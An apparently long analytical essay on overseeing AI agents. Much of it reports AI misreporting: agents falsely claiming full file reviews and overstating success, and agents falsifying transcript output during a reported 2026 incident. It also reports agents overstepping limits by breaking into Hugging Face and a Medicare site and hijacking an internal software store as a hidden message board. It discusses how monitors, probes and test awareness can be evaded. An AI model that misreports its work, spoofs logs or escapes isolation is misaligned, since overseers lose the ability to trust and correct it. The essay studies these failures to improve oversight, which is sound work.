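In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) compare an agent with sub-agents to a principal. The agent divides up a task, gives each sub-agent a part, and combines their answers. It doesn't automatically see what they read, and its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) is too small for all of it. It may not see their written reasoning either.

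Rauba and colleagues worry that sub-agents with aims of their own could exploit this. Their position paper doesn't test such a system, and much of their evidence for divergent aims comes from simulated settings. Even an honest sub-agent that reduces 200 pages to a paragraph leaves its supervisor unaware of the rest. A human overseer can see more than the supervising agent, because the software can store every sub-agent's trace.

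Agents also lose information about their own past. When an agent's history gets too long for its context window, the software replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) lists Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent among the systems that do this periodically. The summary is then the only history the agent has, as *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) explains, and the next compaction summarises that summary along with what has happened since. If an instruction from the first hour had a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

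*You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that records coin tosses. Each toss is one bit, so a summary with room for 1,000 bits can't list 1,001 tosses, although it could still give the number of heads. The paper argues that an agent can do long tasks without seeing its whole history if it can look up old results when it needs them. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* describes a method for removing unsupported reasoning from summaries. It checks whether each entry came from the agent's environment, such as a tool's output, or from memory the agent had already accepted. A false entry that got into memory earlier might still pass.

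After compaction, an agent relies on a summary of its earlier work, so it may give a false report in good faith. The software could avoid this by having the agent write its report from the full log.

The 90% in these examples is only an illustration, and experiments on repeated rewriting show the direction of the loss better than its size. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed text through chains of language models, mainly by translating it between languages, and found that longer chains distorted it more. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), people summarised other people's summaries of research papers. At every step, they kept fewer key phrases than a control group did. The summaries preserved the essential facts worst, particularly a study's outcomes and conclusion, and often made less important details more prominent. If agents' summaries have the same flaw, an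 overseer might learn how long a job took but not that it had failed.

### How accurately agents describe their own work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents tell the truth about how much they have read. The researchers gave 12 models five jobs that each required reviewing a set of files, such as checking mathematical proofs or auditing the security of a billing service. All the files fitted within the models' context windows. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent's tool results included even one line found only in that file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

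The table's first column of figures gives the share of all runs in which the agent opened every file. The other columns divide the incomplete runs by what the agent told the user.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
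| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

In this test, agents falsely claimed a full review in 409 runs and opened every file in 366, so a claim of full review was more likely to be false than true.

The false claims hid mistakes. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed 77%, but their users knew to look again. Agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read enough. When an agent had read all the evidence for a defect, it reported the defect 83% of the time.

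In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or forbade six of the models to use sub-agents. Sub-agents helped the models open more files, but when a review was still incomplete, the final report misled the user in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Misleading reports became more common with sub-agents among the Claude models. This is consistent with the supervising agent passing on its sub-agents' claims without checking them, which Anthropic has acknowledged Opus 5 can do.

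These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues chose large, awkward sets of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. Yang and colleagues used a more typical sample. They took one report from each of several hundred randomly chosen conversations between developers and coding agents and checked it against the record of the work. They found that 162 of the 435 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support. The comparable figure from Smyth and colleagues is 55% of runs, including those with complete reviews.

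Yang and colleagues also studied 339 false claims that agents had admitted to after a user objected. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent had changed a program to create missing database tables, and said the tables would now exist when needed. Only after the user restarted the program and got the same errors did the agent find that its code discarded every instruction to the database, because each one began with a comment. Users had to send an average of 4.3 more messages to deal with problems like this.

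Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests agents on building other agents, found nine final reports that conflicted with the record, and in all nine the agent claimed to have completed the task. None of the 21 reports in which agents admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the record. This small sample is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 13% for such admissions, but it suggests that a reviewer with little time should check claims of success first.

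Smyth and colleagues, like Mitchell and colleagues, suspect that training rewards confident-sounding reports whether or not they are true, but their study didn't test this. OpenAI had tried to correct similar false claims in an earlier model, o3, by rewarding it for admitting failure on impossible tasks. This evidently wasn't enough, because the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

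An overseer can catch many false claims by comparing the report with the trace. Yang and colleagues built a detector by giving GPT-6 Astra the report, the trace and a guide to the kinds of false claim they had found. It scored 93% on a measure that averages performance on accurate and inaccurate reports, about 13 percentage points higher than the same model scored when they simply asked it to find false claims. This is encouraging, but the quality of the trace limits how accurate the detector can be.

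### Actions, written reasoning and activations

A trace contains two kinds of evidence about an agent: its actions and its written reasoning. Developers can also examine activations, the numbers a model computes as it turns its input into an output.

The record of actions is usually the best evidence of what an agent did. The deployer holds most of it, and the services the agent used have their own logs. The record often doesn't show why the agent acted, and the agent may have altered it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found such alterations after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had been working on a security test and wrongly believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts for cheating. They looked for ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 of about 1,300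 transcripts (7%) contained output they had falsified.

All the falsification METR found was small, and the preparations for it were visible in the transcripts. METR couldn't rule out that it had missed something subtler. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the transcripts OpenAI gave METR differ from those logs.

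Written reasoning can reveal an agent's purpose, sometimes before it acts. In one of the falsified transcripts, the agent seemed to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". In its reasoning, the agent then celebrated that the trick had worked. METR found that agents that joined the attack often recognised that it was outside their task. They showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, even though a scorer with the whole transcript could have read it. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning.

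Investigators have less access to agents' reasoning than to their actions. OpenAI let METR's investigators read raw reasoning on its premises but allowed them to publish only 30 extracts. The written reasoning can also be incomplete. In a 2025 test, researchers at Anthropic added hints to exam questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. An agent planning a break-in over hundreds of steps probably has to write down more of its plan than a model answering one question. But in September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, so the reasoning of future agents may show less of their plans than that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

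Activations could in principle reveal something that an agent neither does nor writes. Only those who run the model can record them, which excludes a customer who uses it over the internet. A probe learns to recognise worrying patterns from labelled examples, so it may miss an unfamiliar kind of misconduct. It produces a score without an explanation, so a reviewer still has to read the trace to find out what happened. OpenAI randomly checks what its probes pass, which suggests that it doesn't yet trust them to clear an agent.

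The best protection against a falsified trace is probably a log that the agent can't reach. Hugging Face had one. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of reconstructing about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from logs on a machine they had used and matching them against its own platform's logs.

### When anyone read the records

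OpenAI's systems had recorded most of what its agents did in the incidents of summer 2026. The table shows how long people took to notice and to tell others.

| What the agents did | Date | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into the Medicare statistics site | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | To Services Australia, 10 September |
| Took control of a software store inside OpenAI | 26 June | Alert on 27 June; takeover found on 5 July | To the software's maker, 6 July |
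| Broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | OpenAI, 19 July | Publicly, by 26 August |

Well before July, people at OpenAI had seen that agents meant to be isolated from each other were leaving messages in the software store, which was meant only for installing programs. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent doing this in late May, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded worked out that agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

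On 5 July, after the store crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. Staff took the store offline, blocked the routes they knew about and restarted the tests two days later. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice several warning signs and act on them. The on-call staff had read the records and understood much of what they meant, but the people who could have acted on that information didn't receive it.

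Comparing records with Hugging Face also helped OpenAI recognise that its agents had attacked the company. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, and at first nobody connected it to the attack. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already done its own investigation, found the same account and replaced two of the credentials.

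The investigators had more material than they could read. METR received over 70,000 messages and files from the message board, along with the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). It estimates that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.

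Three people worked on this investigation at OpenAI for six days and left most of the reading to AI agents, which often directed sub-agents and produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent describing how an attacker had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR says a similar investigation would have been impossible in that time without AI, but that it has less confidence in its findings than it would in a simpler case. It tried to limit this loss of confidence by reading selected extracts itself, but they were often hard to interpret without context.

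The table's dates can't show how quickly companies usually detect misconduct, because they cover only cases that somebody found. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

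### Measuring what reaches the overseer

A company could measure how much its overseers miss by planting faults and timing how long people take to find them. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files that agents reviewed, but to test oversight, the company would have to plant misconduct in an agent's own work before the agent wrote its report. For example, it could edit a recorded session so that the agent appeared to have opened a forbidden file, then let a copy of the agent continue from there.

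Different reviewers would then get different evidence about the same sessions. Suppose that reviewers with the full trace find 90 out of 100 planted faults, those with a summary of it find 60, and those with only the agent's report find 20. An overseer who read the summary would then miss a third of the faults that a reader of the trace could find. Repeating the test with summaries of summaries would show whether each further layer loses a similar share, as in Williamson's model.

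For each fault, the company should record when the log captured it, when an alert went off, when a person opened the alert and when that person understood the fault. In the June alert at OpenAI, understanding the fault took much longer than the first three steps. The company also has to count the faults that nobody finds. If reviewers find 8 out of 20 faults within a day and the other 12 are still undiscovered after a month, the average time to find those 8 is less than a day, but the median for all 20 is over a month.

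Some of the planted sessions should contain falsified output, to test whether the company's reviewers notice when the trace doesn't match an independent network log. The reviewers shouldn't know which sessions are tests, and the planted misconduct should include kinds that the automated monitors have never seen. A monitor trained on the Hugging Face transcripts might find every copy of that attack within minutes and still miss another case like the Medicare one.

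## How far lessons from other settings carry over

Most of the long-term evidence about oversight at a distance comes from trading companies, modern firms, spacecraft and robotaxis, because AI agents have been in use for only a few years. Whether a method from one of these settings will work on AI agents depends on why it worked there. Writers on AI risk have debated this since 2019, mainly with regard to the economic theory of delegation.

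### Is AI risk an ordinary agency problem?

The dispute began with *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He thought the most likely catastrophe would be gradual. Machine learning would make society much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, but not at pursuing what people really want. Police might reduce complaints, for example, while giving people a false sense of security. Some AI systems might also seek influence for its own sake until people lost control.

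The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that Christiano's fear is about delegation, which economists have studied in depth. When a principal can't see everything her delegates know and do, they can earn an agency rent, a gain beyond what they would need to accept the job. Hanson finds it plausible that losses from delegation grow roughly in proportion to the work, so a principal who gets twice as much value from her delegates would also lose about twice as much. Christiano's fear, as Hanson reads it, requires the losses to grow faster than the value.

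Economists have found that delegation gets harder when actions are hidden, results are noisy, or delegates are difficult to replace or can easily coordinate, but they haven't found that smarter delegates make it harder. Their models usually assume that delegates are perfectly rational, and the delegates still earn only modest rents. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king choosing advisers, and suspects that smarter advisers would leave the child better off. He thinks anyone who believes AI is different should have to show why.

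This argument supports applying lessons from other settings to AI, but the economists' list offers mixed support. Copying makes an AI agent easy to replace, and logs show what it did. Both should help the overseer. But copies can coordinate, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board.

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong answered Hanson with historical examples of child kings who were betrayed. Richard III, the protector of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, lost his throne to his main administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists study settings where strong institutions punish such betrayals, so their results may not apply to AI agents that institutions can't restrain.

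A commenter objected that Armstrong had selected only child rulers who lost their thrones. To show that a gap in ability makes delegation more dangerous, he would need to show that advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones. The objection seems right, but Armstrong's main point still holds and gives the pessimists some support, because the modest rents Hanson describes do depend on somebody being able to detect and punish betrayal.

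### What the economics leaves open

For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) reviewed that literature and consulted several economists. They concluded that it provides little evidence for or against either Christiano's scenario or a sudden accident with a very capable AI.

Christiano said he expected AI systems to earn ordinary rents, but he worried that they would accumulate these rents and eventually have more influence over the future than people do. Measuring rents wouldn't reveal this danger. Similarly, an economist who measured only how well a bodyguard did his job would miss that he had saved his wages, bought a gun and later shot his employer.

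Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett discussed an example with Carlier and Davidson in which someone rewards an AI for reducing carbon dioxide, thinking only of carbon capture, but the AI finds a chemical reaction that would indirectly kill everyone. Economists could easily model this, but they would learn little, because the disaster follows directly from the assumptions. The modest rents in their usual models aren't evidence against such accidents, because those models assume the accidents away. The Medicare break-in was a much smaller surprise of this kind, since OpenAI presumably hadn't expected its agent to look for a published figure inside a server.

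Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. This considerably weakens Hanson's argument, because researchers can't have found cleverer agents harmless if they have hardly ever studied them. But it gives the pessimists little support, since it doesn't show that cleverer agents are harmful.

Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that differing interests and imperfect monitoring would always leave the agent some rent. Wei Dai, a commenter, pointed to a model in which both conditions hold but the agent gets no rent, and they changed "will" to "could".

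An invented example shows how this can happen. Careful work costs a delegate £10 in effort and succeeds 80% of the time, while careless work costs him nothing and succeeds 40% of the time. The principal sees only whether the work succeeded. If she can't fine him, she has to pay £25 for each success to make careful work worthwhile for him. He then earns £20 on average, which is £10 more than his effort costs. But if she pays £15 for success and fines him £10 for failure, careful work earns him £10 on average, which just covers his effort, and careless work earns him nothing on average. He has no reason to prefer careless work and gets no rent, although she sees no more than before.

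In this example the rent depends on whether the delegate can pay a fine. Competition can also reduce it, and Carlier and Davidson expect that copying may increase competition between AI agents. Their correction slightly favours the optimists, because it means an AI agent does not necessarily gain from imperfect monitoring. It is also unclear what a rent would be for an agent that nobody pays. Carlier and Davidson suggest extra computing power, but an agent that stops running when its task ends may be unable to keep any. For now, an overseer probably loses more from bad work and damage than from anything the agent gains.

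### Comparing the settings

Later writers disagree about how literally to apply the theory. Rauba and colleagues apply it to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that conflict with its overseer's. An agent that misbehaves unseen after deployment resembles an employee who neglects his work, a problem economists call moral hazard, to which an employer can respond with better monitoring. An agent that hides its aims until deployment resembles someone selling a faulty used car. Economists call this adverse selection, and a buyer can respond by inspecting the car more closely. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly suggests that organisations screen a model before adopting it, monitor its output and consider incentives.

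Rauba and colleagues expect economic models to fit AI agents because developers train them to optimise objectives. But an agent trained on one objective won't necessarily respond to a new bonus or fine. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think it is a mistake to equate software with human delegates. The law disciplines people partly by making them liable when they exceed their authority, and software doesn't fear liability. Desai and Riedl also distinguish language-model agents from self-driving cars, which work within fixed limits.

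The table compares AI agents, here meaning language-model agents run by a deployer, with the four older settings.

| Feature | Trading companies' delegates | Modern firms' employees | Spacecraft | Robotaxis | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do pay, career and penalties influence it? | Yes, if he expects to stay | Yes | No | No | Unreliably |
| Does it have aims of its own? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Sometimes, at least in experiments |
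| Do many copies share one fault? | No | No | Rarely, as there are few copies | Yes | Yes |
| Can the overseer record and replay its acts? | Letters and accounts only | Partial records, no replay | Telemetry and simulation | Sensor records and simulation | Nearly full records, imperfect replay |
| Is its task narrow? | Fairly | Varies | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Can it tell when someone is watching? | Often | Often | No | No | Sometimes |
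| How fast does it act? | A few important decisions a day | Many decisions a day | Slowly on Mars, quickly in a flyby | Fractions of a second | Often seconds |

An AI agent can have a task as broad as an employee's, but it acts at machine speed and every copy of it has the same faults. No older setting combines all three features.

Engineers sometimes guard against errors by having three computers vote on what a machine should do, but this works less well when the computers share faults. If each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are wrong together only about 0.03% of the time. But three copies of an AI agent may all misread the same instruction, and if their errors always coincide, the vote is wrong 1% of the time. A manager would usually get a better second opinion from three colleagues than from three copies of an agent. An advantage of copies is that one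 repair can reach all of them, as Waymo's school-bus update did.

### Audits and penalties

In the earlier example, an employer could deter a delegate from skipping tasks by checking just over 4% of them, because the delegate minded the penalty. An agent that doesn't mind the penalty would skip as many tasks as it would without checks, and the employer would miss about 96% of the skipped tasks.

Developers use something like a penalty in training when they give a model low scores for bad answers. Desai and Riedl warn against interpreting these scores as pain. Training changes a model's later behaviour even if the model never anticipated the score, whereas deterrence works only on an agent that expects a penalty and acts to avoid it.

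*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respond to this kind of threat. Agents based on four older models wrote product listings for a simulated marketplace, where inventing attractive features helped them win sales. Buyers' complaints lowered a seller's rating, which reduced its later sales. The researchers told the agents to be honest but also to win, and warned some of them about the penalty. Even with the warning, two of the models invented 43% and 48% of the features they added, and the other two invented 72% and 81%. The warning had a clear benefit only for the first two, so an overseer can't assume that a threat will work on the next model.

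Audits are still useful for finding faults to repair. Suppose copies of one agent do 10,000 tasks a day and skip 2% of them, all for the same reason. Reviewers who check 4% of the tasks will find about eight of the 200 skipped tasks. If the company can repair the shared cause, it will also prevent more skips like the ones the reviewers missed. If 200 employees had each skipped a task, they would probably have had different reasons, and correcting eight employees would leave most of the problem in place.

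### Reputation and lasting identity

A trader who cheated the Hudson's Bay Company risked his own name and his own future pay. It is harder to say who would suffer from an AI agent's bad reputation. A deployer can discard a bad record by starting a new copy under another name. It can also run a new model under an old name whose good record came from a different model.

The cost of a new name also limits how much a bad reputation can hurt. If a low rating costs a seller £100 in sales but a new account costs £5, and buyers trust new sellers as much as established ones, cheating costs the seller only £5.

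The marketplace experiment also tested what happens when a seller can't change its name. By itself, losing rating and sales hardly changed how much the agents lied. The researchers then sent sellers a short note after their rating fell, telling them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them, without mentioning honesty. When the software kept this lesson in the agent's memory for the rest of the run, the share of invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Without the memory, sellers began lying again once their ratings recovered.

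Yang, Wang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty. But they report that showing the note in every round made the sellers honest even when they lost nothing by lying, so the wording of the note may explain much of the effect.

Ratings can protect buyers even if they don't change how agents behave, because sellers with low ratings sell less. The difficulty is that buyers sometimes complain about honest sellers by mistake. If $r$ is a seller's rating from 0 to 1 and $D$ is the share of buyers who complain, the researchers' rule lowers the rating by

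$$c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\,D-\tau)$$

Here $c$ sets the overall severity, and the rule ignores any complaint rate below $\tau$, which was about 7.5%. Honest sellers, whose complaint rate was around 5%, kept all their sales, compared with 91% under a flat penalty. The researchers assumed that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so complain about them less often. They therefore set $\lambda$ to about 3.6, which penalises a top-rated seller 4.6 times as heavily as a bottom-rated seller for each excess complaint.

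An overseer could use a similar rule without knowing which claims are true. But the rating has to stay with the agent that earned it, so the agent would need an identifier that is hard to discard and that records every change of model.

### Spacecraft methods and strategic agents

The tone that Deep Space 1 sent its controllers could be wrong because of a software fault, but not because the spacecraft meant to deceive them. An AI agent that acts strategically toward its overseers may choose what to report in order to influence them.

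Suppose 1% of an agent's sessions contain serious misconduct, and separate software chooses the tone and misses a tenth of those sessions. The chance of misconduct after an "all well" tone is then about 0.1%. If the agent chooses the tone itself and conceals all its misconduct, the chance is still 1%, the same as without a tone.

Test results may be less reliable for AI agents than for rovers. If a simulation is accurate, a rover's software will treat a simulated slope like a real one. But AI agents may try to infer whether they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, according to research that Rauba and colleagues cite. OpenAI's agents went further and falsified some of their transcripts.

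Many failures involve no strategy. The agent that used one fruit fly to represent a group seems to have made an ordinary mistake, and spacecraft engineers' methods would work well for mistakes like that. An overseer could look for strategic behaviour by replaying the same sessions with and without signs of monitoring. If the agent behaves worse without those signs, the overseer shouldn't rely on its reports or test results. If it behaves the same, the overseer has learned less, because the agent may have noticed that both sessions were tests.

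Some methods for overseeing spacecraft don't require trusting the craft's own report. Rover teams simulate commands before sending them, and controllers can treat a missed scheduled transmission as an alarm. An overseer of AI agents can do both, and can also have a program outside the agent's control choose the tone that reports the agent's status.

### Lessons that do carry over

Reviewing an agent's work more often helps whether the agent is careless or dishonest, because either problem can be found sooner. Frequent review is also much easier with software than it was with sailing ships.

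Restricting what an agent may do without approval doesn't depend on its motives either. The Hudson's Bay Company struggled to enforce its bans on private trade, but software can block any payment above a limit. Desai and Riedl point out that an agent can't buy two pints of blueberries without the seller's cooperation. Sellers can control such purchases through application programming interfaces (APIs), which define the requests one program may make of another.

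Desai and Riedl are persuasive about ordinary purchases, but a restriction is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. The agent that broke into the Medicare site made the server carry out instructions it was never meant to accept. Carlier and Davidson observe that economists who study how to restrict a delegate's choices assume the restrictions will hold, so that research doesn't help here. The overseer has to test the restrictions separately, preferably by having people attack them.

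Independent sources of information are useful because they don't depend on the agent's honesty or competence. Cameras on school buses recorded Waymo's violations, and Hugging Face's own logs recorded the attack on its systems. A monitor built on the same model as the agent is a weaker check because it may share the agent's blind spots.

In some respects, the overseer of an AI agent has an easier job than any trading company's directors did. Dismissing a trader could take a year to have any effect, while a deployer can cancel an agent's credentials in seconds. The deployer can also test a correction on one copy of the agent before applying it to the other copies.

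It may also be easier to let outsiders know what an AI agent is allowed to do than what a human delegate is. Under American agency law, a human delegate who conceals whom he represents becomes personally liable for the contract. This encourages disclosure but can't force it. Desai and Riedl argue that developers can build such disclosure into software, leaving the software little room to deviate. That is more plausible for the software around an agent than for the agent's own statements, which are often false. For example, if a purchasing agent has a £500 limit, the deployer's software could attach a verified statement of the limit to every order. A supplier's system could then automatically reject a £700 order, whatever the agent had written in it.
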